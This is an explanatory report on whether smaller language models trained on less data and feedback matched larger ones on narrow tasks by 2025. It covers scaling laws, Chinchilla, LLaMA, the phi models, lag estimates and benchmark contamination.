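# Whether smaller models trained with less data and less human feedback could match larger ones on narrow tasks by 2025

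## What does the claim say, and what would count as a match?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and its size is how many it has. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters and small ones have a few billion, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models*. Larger models cost more because a computer has to hold every parameter in working memory while the model runs, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains, and because training them takes more arithmetic.

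Around 2021, people began to predict that by 2025 small models would match much larger ones on narrow tasks. They expected better network designs, access to stored documents and new training methods to make up for fewer parameters, less training text and less human feedback. Several forecasters put dates on parts of this prediction, though nobody seems to have published all of it as a single forecast. The parts can come true separately, and whether a given result confirms any of them depends on what the small model is compared with.

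### From raw text to an assistant

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to follow through training because the institute published the data and code for every stage. It comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Developers start with web pages, academic papers and computer code. Software removes duplicates, favours the better pages and cuts the text into *tokens*, the words and word fragments used as units to measure training text. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining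 for the 7-billion-parameter model, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 billion tokens that include many long documents.

The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may answer and then write more questions like it. *Fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of examples, turns it into an assistant. For the chat version, the Olmo team trained the model on 2,152,112 prompts paired with good answers, including conversations, programming exercises and requests that call for a software tool. The team then trained it to prefer the better of two answers to each of 259,922 prompts.

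Human feedback usually enters training through comparisons like these. The term *human feedback* covers people's demonstrations, ratings or comparisons of model outputs, used as a training signal. *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2024) describes the standard method as rewarding behaviours that people favour and penalising those they rate poorly. The Olmo team mostly left people out of this step. For many pairs, it took the better answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and for others a GPT model did the judging. In the last stage, the model trained on problems where the reward came from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer was correct, which researchers call a *verifiable reward*.

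### What is supposed to shrink

The claim involves four quantities that can be reduced: parameters, pretraining tokens, labelled examples of the task (inputs with the right answer attached) and human judgments. They need not fall together. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, compared with about 6.1 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, fewer than the smaller one.

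A training set can also contain many task examples but very little human judgment. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model for the tutoring platform Preply on about 187,000 examples. A larger model, GPT-5.4, labeled the examples, and the human annotators worked on the tests.

A smaller model sometimes needs more labelled examples of a task than a larger one. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Mathur, Popuri and colleagues at Walmart (2026) trained a classifier on 21,000 survey comments. They based it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 with at most a few hundred million parameters, and put the cost of human labelling at about $11,000. The much larger GPT-3.5 did the same job less accurately, but with nine examples or fewer. The smaller model was pretrained on far less text but used thousands of times as many task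 examples.

The claim leaves out a fifth quantity, *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving the parameters and quadrupling the text doubles the compute. In the Olmo team's training runs, each processor handled 7,700 tokens a second for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,960 for the 32-billion-parameter one. At those speeds, pretraining the larger model took about 3.6 times as much processor time, although it used 7% less text.

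### What a narrow task is

A narrow task is a well-defined job with a fixed kind of input and a checkable output. The Walmart classifier is a simple example, assigning each survey comment one of 16 topics. In Preply's more complex task, the model receives a learner's sentence and a corrected version of it, names which of 34 grammar concepts the learner attempted, copies the exact words in question and marks each use as correct or incorrect. A program can score nearly all of this by comparing strings.

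A third case is choosing a software tool. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can pick the right function and fill in the right values. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, a Chinese model family, scored 60.2, slightly ahead of their own 32-billion-parameter model at 58.8. But Qwen 3's 32-billion-parameter version scored 63.1, so size still helped within that family.

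Some tasks, such as summarising conversations, are borderline. Quanta Magazine lists this among the narrow tasks at which small models excel, but a summary has no single correct answer, and two careful judges can disagree about which of two summaries is better. A general-purpose chatbot is clearly outside the definition.

### Three choices behind the word "match"

Before a comparison, an experimenter chooses the large model, how to prepare it and which questions to ask, and each of these choices can reverse the result.

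A small model can be compared with a *prompted baseline*, a large model given only instructions or a few examples, or with a *tuned baseline*, a large model fine-tuned on the same task data as the small one. Most of the striking wins for small models are over prompted baselines. In the Preply study, the 0.8-billion-parameter model found 85% of the annotations in a test of 689 learner utterances, with concept, words and verdict all correct, against 76% for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol. The same small model found 0.2% before fine-tuning, so nearly all of its performance came from task training, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not receive.

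The comparison also depends on how much effort the experimenter puts into the prompt. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares tuned small models with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying relations between things named in a text. The large models were given no examples and were limited to 64 output tokens, too few for extended reasoning.

Fewer studies compare against tuned baselines. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) reports fine-tuning several models to draft traffic plans for Wisconsin. Before fine-tuning, the models' average scores differed by more than 4 points. Afterwards, the best five were within 1.3 points of each other, and going from 7 or 8 billion parameters to 14 billion added little. This is better evidence that size stopped mattering, but it covers only a twofold range of sizes, and drafting is harder to check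 than classification.

The right baseline depends on the question. A company choosing between renting a large model and training a small one may care only about the prompted baseline, since that is how it would use the large model. That comparison doesn't show whether the number of parameters matters in itself. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper in favour of small models, describes the opposing view that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any single language task. If that view assumes equal training for both, a small model trained on the task would not disprove it by beating a large model that had no training on the task.

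The choice of large model matters just as much. It can be a *frontier model*, one of the most capable at the time, or a fixed model from the past. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compiled scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test is broader than a narrow task, but it puts old and new models on one scale. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% in December 2024. The GPT-4 of June 2023 scored 31%, although Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. But Phi-4 trailed OpenAI's o1, released a week earlier, which scored 75%.

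Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag persists, small models will eventually overtake any given model but never catch up with the latest frontier models. The Walmart study, published in October 2026, used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and lists a comparison with current models as future work.

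The choice of test also matters, because anyone can download a public test, and its questions can end up in training data, a problem known as *contamination*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents an extreme case. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order, with the official solutions and a typo from the original. Its average over 20 tests was 85.2, the highest of four base models. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions unaided, but two of the other three models lost less than 2 points under the same rule.

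Many public tests are more reliable than this. *GIM* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between model scores on the public and private parts of one test, across 47 model configurations. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, the public score ranged from 0.8 points below the private one to 9.6 points above it, depending on the model. Its makers treat such gaps as a warning sign but do not call them proof of memorisation.

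It is also unclear whether leaked test questions favour small or large models. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares models trained with and without leaked mathematics questions. For base models and those given ordinary fine-tuning, leaks inflated scores more as model size grew, which would favour the large model. After reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards, the inflation shrank with size. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. A test whose developers kept the questions private or wrote them after training ended avoids leaks and much of the optimisation for particular benchmarks.

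### The same small model, winning and losing

Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages into 20 categories. It fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 labelled messages, then tests it against two large models, one current and one two years old. The figures below are invented, and each is a percentage of messages sorted correctly.

| Model | Public test | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, tuned | 91 | 86 |
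| Two-year-old large model, prompted | 84 | 82 |
| Two-year-old large model, tuned | 90 | 84 |
| Current large model, prompted | 89 | 88 |
| Current large model, tuned | 95 | 93 |

The small model beats the two-year-old model on both tests. It beats the current model, given only instructions, by 91 to 89 on the public test but loses to it by 86 to 88 on the fresh one. If the bank fine-tunes the current model on the same 5,000 messages, the small model loses on both tests. An enthusiast could accurately report 91 to 84, against the two-year-old model on the public test, and a sceptic 86 to 93, against the fine-tuned model on the fresh test.

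The margin also needs to be defined. If each test has 500 messages, a score near 90 has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a 2-point lead may be due to chance. "Match" could mean a score within that error, within some agreed margin, or an outright win.

### "Small" and "by 2025"

No fixed boundary separates small models from large ones. A 70-billion-parameter model is small next to one with 280 billion and large next to one with 4 billion. Chen and Varoquaux therefore define size only relative to the model being compared against. Others set cutoffs, which vary. The position paper on agents calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough for one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) cites one survey with an upper limit of roughly 30 billion and another with a limit of 5 billion, and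 calls anything below 3 billion "tiny". *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) classes a 20-billion model as medium.

The deadline is ambiguous as well. "By 2025" can mean before the year began or before it ended. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, requires its questions to state dates explicitly, as in "before January 1, 2040", and its *Question Approval Checklist* asks for the month, day and year, so "by 2025" alone would not pass.

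If the forecast was that a model under 10 billion parameters would match the June 2023 GPT-4, which scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, the result depends on whether "by 2025" means the start or the end of the year. In Epoch AI's table, the best score from a model of that size before January 1, 2025 is 30%, by Meta's Llama 3 8B, so the forecast misses the earlier deadline by one point. By August 2025, where the table ends, the best score is 62.6%, by LG's EXAONE-Deep 7.8B. That is about twice the score needed, so the forecast meets the later deadline.

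## How did small models catch up with older, larger ones?

Small models caught up largely because developers trained them on far more text. The first large models they overtook had been trained on surprisingly little text, because a 2020 study had advised developers to use their computing power to make models larger.

### The 2020 scaling laws

*Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of text and compute used to train it. They usually measure performance as *loss*, where lower is better. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in some text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

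Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the parameters cut it by the same percentage, about 5% when text was ample. For a large enough model, doubling the text cut loss by about 6%.

A developer usually has a fixed amount of computing time, though, and must choose between a larger model and more text. To process one token, a network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training compute therefore comes to roughly

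C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They concluded that developers should put most additional compute into size and stop training long before a model had learned all it could. Under their formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. A small model trained on little text would have been at a disadvantage in both size and data.

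### The Chinchilla correction

By early 2022, four of the largest language models had between 175 billion and 530 billion parameters, and each had trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's DeepMind argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was far too little text for models of that size.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) reports results from more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. One set of experiments used nine fixed compute budgets. Within each budget, smaller models trained on more tokens so that total compute stayed the same. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Models below that size were too small to learn all that the text could teach them, and models above it had trained on too little text. As the budget grew, the best model size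 and the best number of tokens each grew roughly with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model should therefore be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the *learning rate*, the size of the adjustment at each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually so that it is small when training ends. Kaplan's team lowered it on the same schedule for every model, and estimated the effect of training on less text by measuring the loss partway through a run, while the rate was still high. A model trained on the same amount of text does better if its schedule ends there, so this method distorted the comparison between runs of different lengths. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

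The DeepMind team then fitted a formula to the final losses of its runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training text. Increasing the size or the amount of text always reduces the loss, but by less and less, and a developer with a fixed budget does best by balancing the two.

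Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, shows the effect of an imbalance between parameters and training data. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took 5.0 × 10²³ operations by the 6 × N × D rule. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 5.9 × 10²³ operations by the same rule. Fuller counts for Gopher range from 5.8 to 6.3 × 10²³, so the two models used about the same amount of compute. The table gives each model's penalties, calculated with the unrounded constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, recovered from comments in the DeepMind paper's source files.

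| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Total penalty | 0.274 | 0.227 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.032 to the formula's total, and its additional text subtracts 0.078. Had DeepMind trained the same 70-billion-parameter network on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the total would have been 0.306, and the predicted loss would have been higher than Gopher's.

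Chinchilla also outscored Gopher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, by 67.6% to 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Hoffmann and colleagues also switched to a newer training algorithm, which did better than Gopher's in their small-scale trials. Chinchilla also trained on more than four times as much text, which made it more likely that its training data included passages from some of the tests. For that reason, they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of word prediction.

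The exact balance between model size and training data is still in dispute. For a model of Gopher's size, the estimated ideal amount of training text is 5.9 trillion tokens based on the best runs in the training curves, 7.1 trillion based on the fixed-budget experiments, and 20.1 trillion based on the formula. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the curves fitted to the fixed-budget experiments, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) raises similar doubts about the formula, which is still widely used. But even the lowest estimate is about 20 times the amount of text Gopher was trained on.

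### A 13-billion-parameter model against GPT-3

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, February 2023) describes four Meta models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It reports that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6 × N × D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
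| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 0.8 × 10²³ |

LLaMA-13B outscored GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which both have scores, by 0.3 to 17.6 points, and was about a point behind on the other two. It also led by 2 to 3 points on reading-comprehension exams for Chinese middle and high school students. Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from published papers, so small leads may come from differences in how each team set up the tests.

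The DeepMind formula gives only a rough idea of how much of this came from additional text, because it was fitted to DeepMind's own data and networks. On GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a 13-billion-parameter model would have had a total penalty of 0.371, compared with 0.283 for GPT-3. With 1 trillion tokens the penalty falls to 0.307, which closes a little over 70% of the gap. LLaMA-13B did better than that, so something besides the amount of text must have helped. Touvron and colleagues filtered their web pages for quality and adopted several network improvements from other models, such as a better way of encoding the position of each word.

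Larger LLaMA models still generally did better than smaller ones trained on the same amount of data. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models both trained on 1 trillion tokens and solved 11.0% and 17.8% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. The 33- and 65-billion-parameter models both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and solved 35.6% and 50.9%. On easier tests the differences were small, and on one set of science questions the 33-billion-parameter model was slightly ahead.

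Chinchilla and LLaMA-13B are therefore mixed evidence for the prediction that small models could match larger ones with less training data. Both matched or beat much larger models, as forecasters had hoped, but Chinchilla needed 4.7 times as much training text as Gopher, and LLaMA-13B needed 3.3 times as much as GPT-3. Only LLaMA-13B saved compute, taking about a quarter as many operations to train as GPT-3.

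### Why developers train past the optimum

Hoffmann's result suggests training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer trains a model once but may run it billions of times, and each token it processes takes about two operations per parameter.

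Touvron and colleagues argued in the LLaMA paper that a large model may be cheaper to train to a given level of performance, but a smaller one trained for longer will be cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended training a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, yet Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was still improving after a trillion.

Each row below is a model that the formula predicts would match Chinchilla's loss with fewer parameters and more training text.

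| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Cost per token when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 20 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 13 billion | 12 trillion | 1.6 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | 106 trillion | 7.6 | 0.10 |

A 20-billion-parameter model takes 9% more compute to train than Chinchilla but less than a third as much to run. The compute saved in running it offsets the extra training compute after about 525 billion tokens, or a billion requests of 525 tokens each. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this trade-off in detail and similarly concludes that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models, and for longer, than Hoffmann's ratio implies.

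Trading size for text stops making sense by the last row, where a 7-billion-parameter model would need 106 trillion tokens. Below about 3.9 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the penalty for size alone exceeds Chinchilla's total penalty. A model below that size could match Chinchilla only with better text, a better network or some other change in training. The real minimum size may be higher, because formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters exaggerate the benefit of more text at extreme ones. Sardana and colleagues found this by training 47 models, though quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

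Developers have trained small models on far more data per parameter than the compute-optimal amount. Meta did this with the smaller Llama 3 models, using more compute in training so that the models would need less to run, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 850 tokens per parameter, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on about 3,700, some 185 times Hoffmann's ratio.

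The largest commercial models shrank for similar reasons. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the sizes, so Erdil inferred them from prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from the original GPT-4 and $10 from GPT-4o, which also answered much faster. The estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. Erdil attributes the shrinkage to several causes, including the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made running costs matter more, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more tokens, which is another reason to keep them small and fast. The move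 from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's also helped, but Erdil notes that this was a one-time gain.

### How fast have models shrunk?

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index report, measures the trend by tracking the smallest model that scores above 60% on MMLU. The smallest it lists for 2022 is Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. For 2024 it is Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction.

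The starting point looks wrong because Chinchilla had already scored 67.6% in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters. Counting from Chinchilla, the required size fell about 18-fold over two years, halving roughly every six months instead of every three or four months.

Whether a small model appears to match a larger one also depends on how hard the test is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the best scores that fine-tuned models can reach as an S-shaped function of pretraining compute. Where the curve flattens at the top, models with very different amounts of compute score about the same. An old, easy test can therefore make a small model look equal to a large one when a harder test would separate them.

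Epoch AI measured how long open models small enough to run on a top gaming graphics card took to match the best models of any size. Its researchers calculated the largest model that fits in the card's memory, assuming that the user stores each parameter in about half a byte, a common way of compressing a model, and reserves some 8 or 9 gigabytes for the text in progress and other overhead. That gave a limit of 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. They then drew one trend line through the best scores of open models under the limit and another through the best scores of any model, and calculated the average time between the lines.

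| Measure | Average lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and the Artificial Analysis index averages several tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the three shorter lags are not independent evidence. LM Arena instead ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers. Small models were about a year behind there, but they were catching up, as their ratings rose by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

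Several of Epoch AI's choices affect the result. Its limit of 40 billion parameters is generous, since some people call a model small only if it has fewer than 10 billion. Its memory calculation allows for 8,000 tokens of text, but some models now write 20,000 tokens of reasoning before they answer, which would take more than twice as much memory for text. The data end in August 2025, and the lag may have changed since.

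The most ambitious estimate came from *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The paper defines a model's *capability density* as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

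To find a model's effective size, the team trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula like Hoffmann's that predicts loss from parameters and tokens. Most of these models were too small to beat random guessing on the tests, so the team used its own larger models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to test score. The researchers can then convert any model's score to a loss, and that loss to a number of parameters, assuming that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

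The team applied the method to 29 open models, using five public tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. A line through the densest models over time implies that density doubles roughly every three months, so a model half the size of today's best open model can match it about three months later. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a later estimate of 3.5 months, based on February 2023 to April 2025.

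Xiao and colleagues attribute most of this growth in density to more and better pretraining data, and note that LLaMA trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Their method counts the benefit of extra text as extra "effective parameters", because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. By Hoffmann's formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 53-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. That alone would give it a density of more than 6, although the formula probably exaggerates the gain at such a high ratio of tokens to parameters. Rising density is good evidence that developers need fewer parameters for a given score, but it doesn't show that they need less data.

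In Epoch AI's table, the smallest model to score at least 57.5% on GPQA Diamond had about 15 billion parameters in December 2024 (Microsoft's Phi-4), 7.8 billion in March 2025 (EXAONE-Deep) and 4.2 billion in August 2025 (Tencent's Hunyuan 4B). The parameter count halved roughly every four months, slightly slower than the Densing Law predicts. But Hunyuan 4B scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, another test that covers academic subjects, against 71% for Phi-4. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) argues that factual knowledge doesn't compress in the way the Densing Law describes, which is one reason such gaps can persist.

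### Do the scores hold on fresh questions?

All of these measurements except the LM Arena votes use tests whose questions have mostly been public for years. If small models had trained on those questions more than large ones had, some of the apparent shrinkage would not be real. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and excluded fine-tuned models because fine-tuning data may contain examples similar to the tests. However, they found that many developers now mix such data into pretraining as well.

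A direct way to check whether a model has memorized an old test is to write new questions in the same style and see whether its scores drop. Zhang and colleagues did this for school arithmetic in 2024 with GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K. A large drop suggests that the model learned the old questions, or learned their style too closely, instead of learning arithmetic.

The tests behind the estimates of shrinkage have leaked to different degrees. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts a question as leaked only if a model writes it out in full, together with its reference answer, when neither was in the prompt. It tested four base models from 2026 on 20 benchmarks. On HumanEval, which is used in the Densing Law, the leaked share was 7% and 9% for two of the models, 74% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and 96% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash. On GSM8K, it was 80% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash and at most 5% for the other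 three. On MMLU, which the AI Index uses, it was under 7% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash and under 1% for the rest.

These models came out after the period that the Densing Law covers, so their leaks don't directly undermine it, but they show that the problem varies greatly between developers. A trend line through the highest scores is especially vulnerable because a single model with leaked answers can set a record and shift the line.

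Developers can also overfit to a test without training on its questions, for example by training on similar ones. The benchmark MaxxBench checks for this by altering the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another test, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking* replicated this and found that the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be somewhat harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

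Some small models' scores seem to hold up when their training data is checked for overlap with the tests. *IronLLM* (2026) searched a compact model's training data for five-word sequences shared with its tests, and for examples close in meaning to a test question even when the wording differed. Removing the overlaps made little difference to most scores and did not lower them systematically. The model's developers ran this check themselves, but it covered paraphrases, which many such checks miss.

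In 2026 the best open models, those whose parameters anyone can download, were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot download. These figures cover nine public and eight private tests and measure the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. On both kinds of test the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and it has grown since.

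Some of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions can perform slightly worse. A few private tests are also not fully private. In at least one case, a developer of closed models had access to the questions, which would make closed models look further ahead than they are.

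Open models can also be large. Some of the best have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, so the lag of open models is only indirect evidence about models that run on a gaming card. If public tests understate how far small models lag by the same factor of nearly two, then where Epoch AI found a lag of about 7 months, on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the true lag would be about 13 months. That is close to the 12.4 months it found on LM Arena, where users ask their own questions.

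## Can better or reused text replace more text?

Chinchilla and LLaMA-13B needed fewer parameters because they were trained on more text. Researchers have also tried to use less text, by selecting or writing better text, training on the same text many times, or using enormous amounts of compute on a very small collection.

Judging these attempts requires two counts. *Distinct tokens* are the tokens in the training collection, each counted once. *Processed tokens* include every repeat, so training for eight passes over a billion tokens uses one billion distinct tokens and eight billion processed ones. Training compute depends on processed tokens, so repeating text can reduce the amount of distinct text needed but not the compute.

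### Textbook-quality text

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model that writes short Python functions. The team suspected that ordinary code is poor teaching material because much of it only sets options or makes no sense without other files.

The phi-1 team started with about 35 billion tokens of public Python code and programming discussions. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 samples for their value to a student learning the basics, and the team trained a simple classifier to imitate those ratings. The classifier kept about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks, with prompts that varied the topic and the intended reader. Training made about eight passes over this combined collection, or 51 billion tokens in total, and took four days on eight processors. The team then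 fine-tuned phi-1 on fewer than 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, each pairing a description of a function with its solution.

The table compares phi-1 with larger models on HumanEval, using the share of problems each solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Parameters | Training collection, in tokens | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (July 2021) | 12 billion | 100 billion | 28.8% |
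| PaLM-Coder (April 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 35.9% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 175 billion | unpublished | 47% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | unpublished | unpublished | 67% |
| StarCoder (May 2023) | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 33.6% |
| WizardCoder (June 2023) | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 57.3% |
| phi-1 (June 2023) | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | 50.6% |

Phi-1 beat StarCoder by 17 points on a set of Python problems, with a twelfth of the parameters and less than 1% of the training text. It lost to GPT-4 and WizardCoder on that set but beat WizardCoder on a second one.

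A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code solved 12% of the HumanEval problems, even after processing about 200 billion tokens. Filtering the code raised that to 18%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%. The exercises made a much larger difference, raising the full-size phi-1 from 29% to 50.6%. They had the same form as the test, a description followed by a function, although the team removed any that resembled actual HumanEval problems. Phi-1 is therefore strong evidence that carefully chosen text can replace a lot of ordinary text on one narrow task whose format the developers know in advance.

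### The later phi models

Microsoft then applied the recipe to general language. For phi-1.5, a model the same size as phi-1, it added roughly 20 billion tokens of synthetic text, which is text written by a language model. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that phi-1.5 did about as well as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model on nearly all the tests. The synthetic text mattered most for reasoning. A version trained only on filtered web text solved under 3% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while a version trained on both kinds of text solved 45% by writing short programs.

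As the phi models became more general, they also used much more text.

| Model | Parameters | Processed tokens | Processed tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 (June 2023) | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 39 |
| phi-3-mini (April 2024) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 |
| phi-3-medium (April 2024) | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 340 |
| phi-4 (December 2024) | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | 710 |

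Phi-4 processed about 200 times as many tokens as phi-1. Its distinct text grew even more, from 7 billion tokens to about 3.3 trillion.

The developers kept choosing text that teaches reasoning rather than facts. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the example of a football result, which might be useful training data for a very large model, but the team would remove it to leave a small model more capacity for reasoning. Phi-3-mini's scores reflect that choice. It beat GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by 82.5% to 78.1%, but lost on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by 64.0% to 85.8%.

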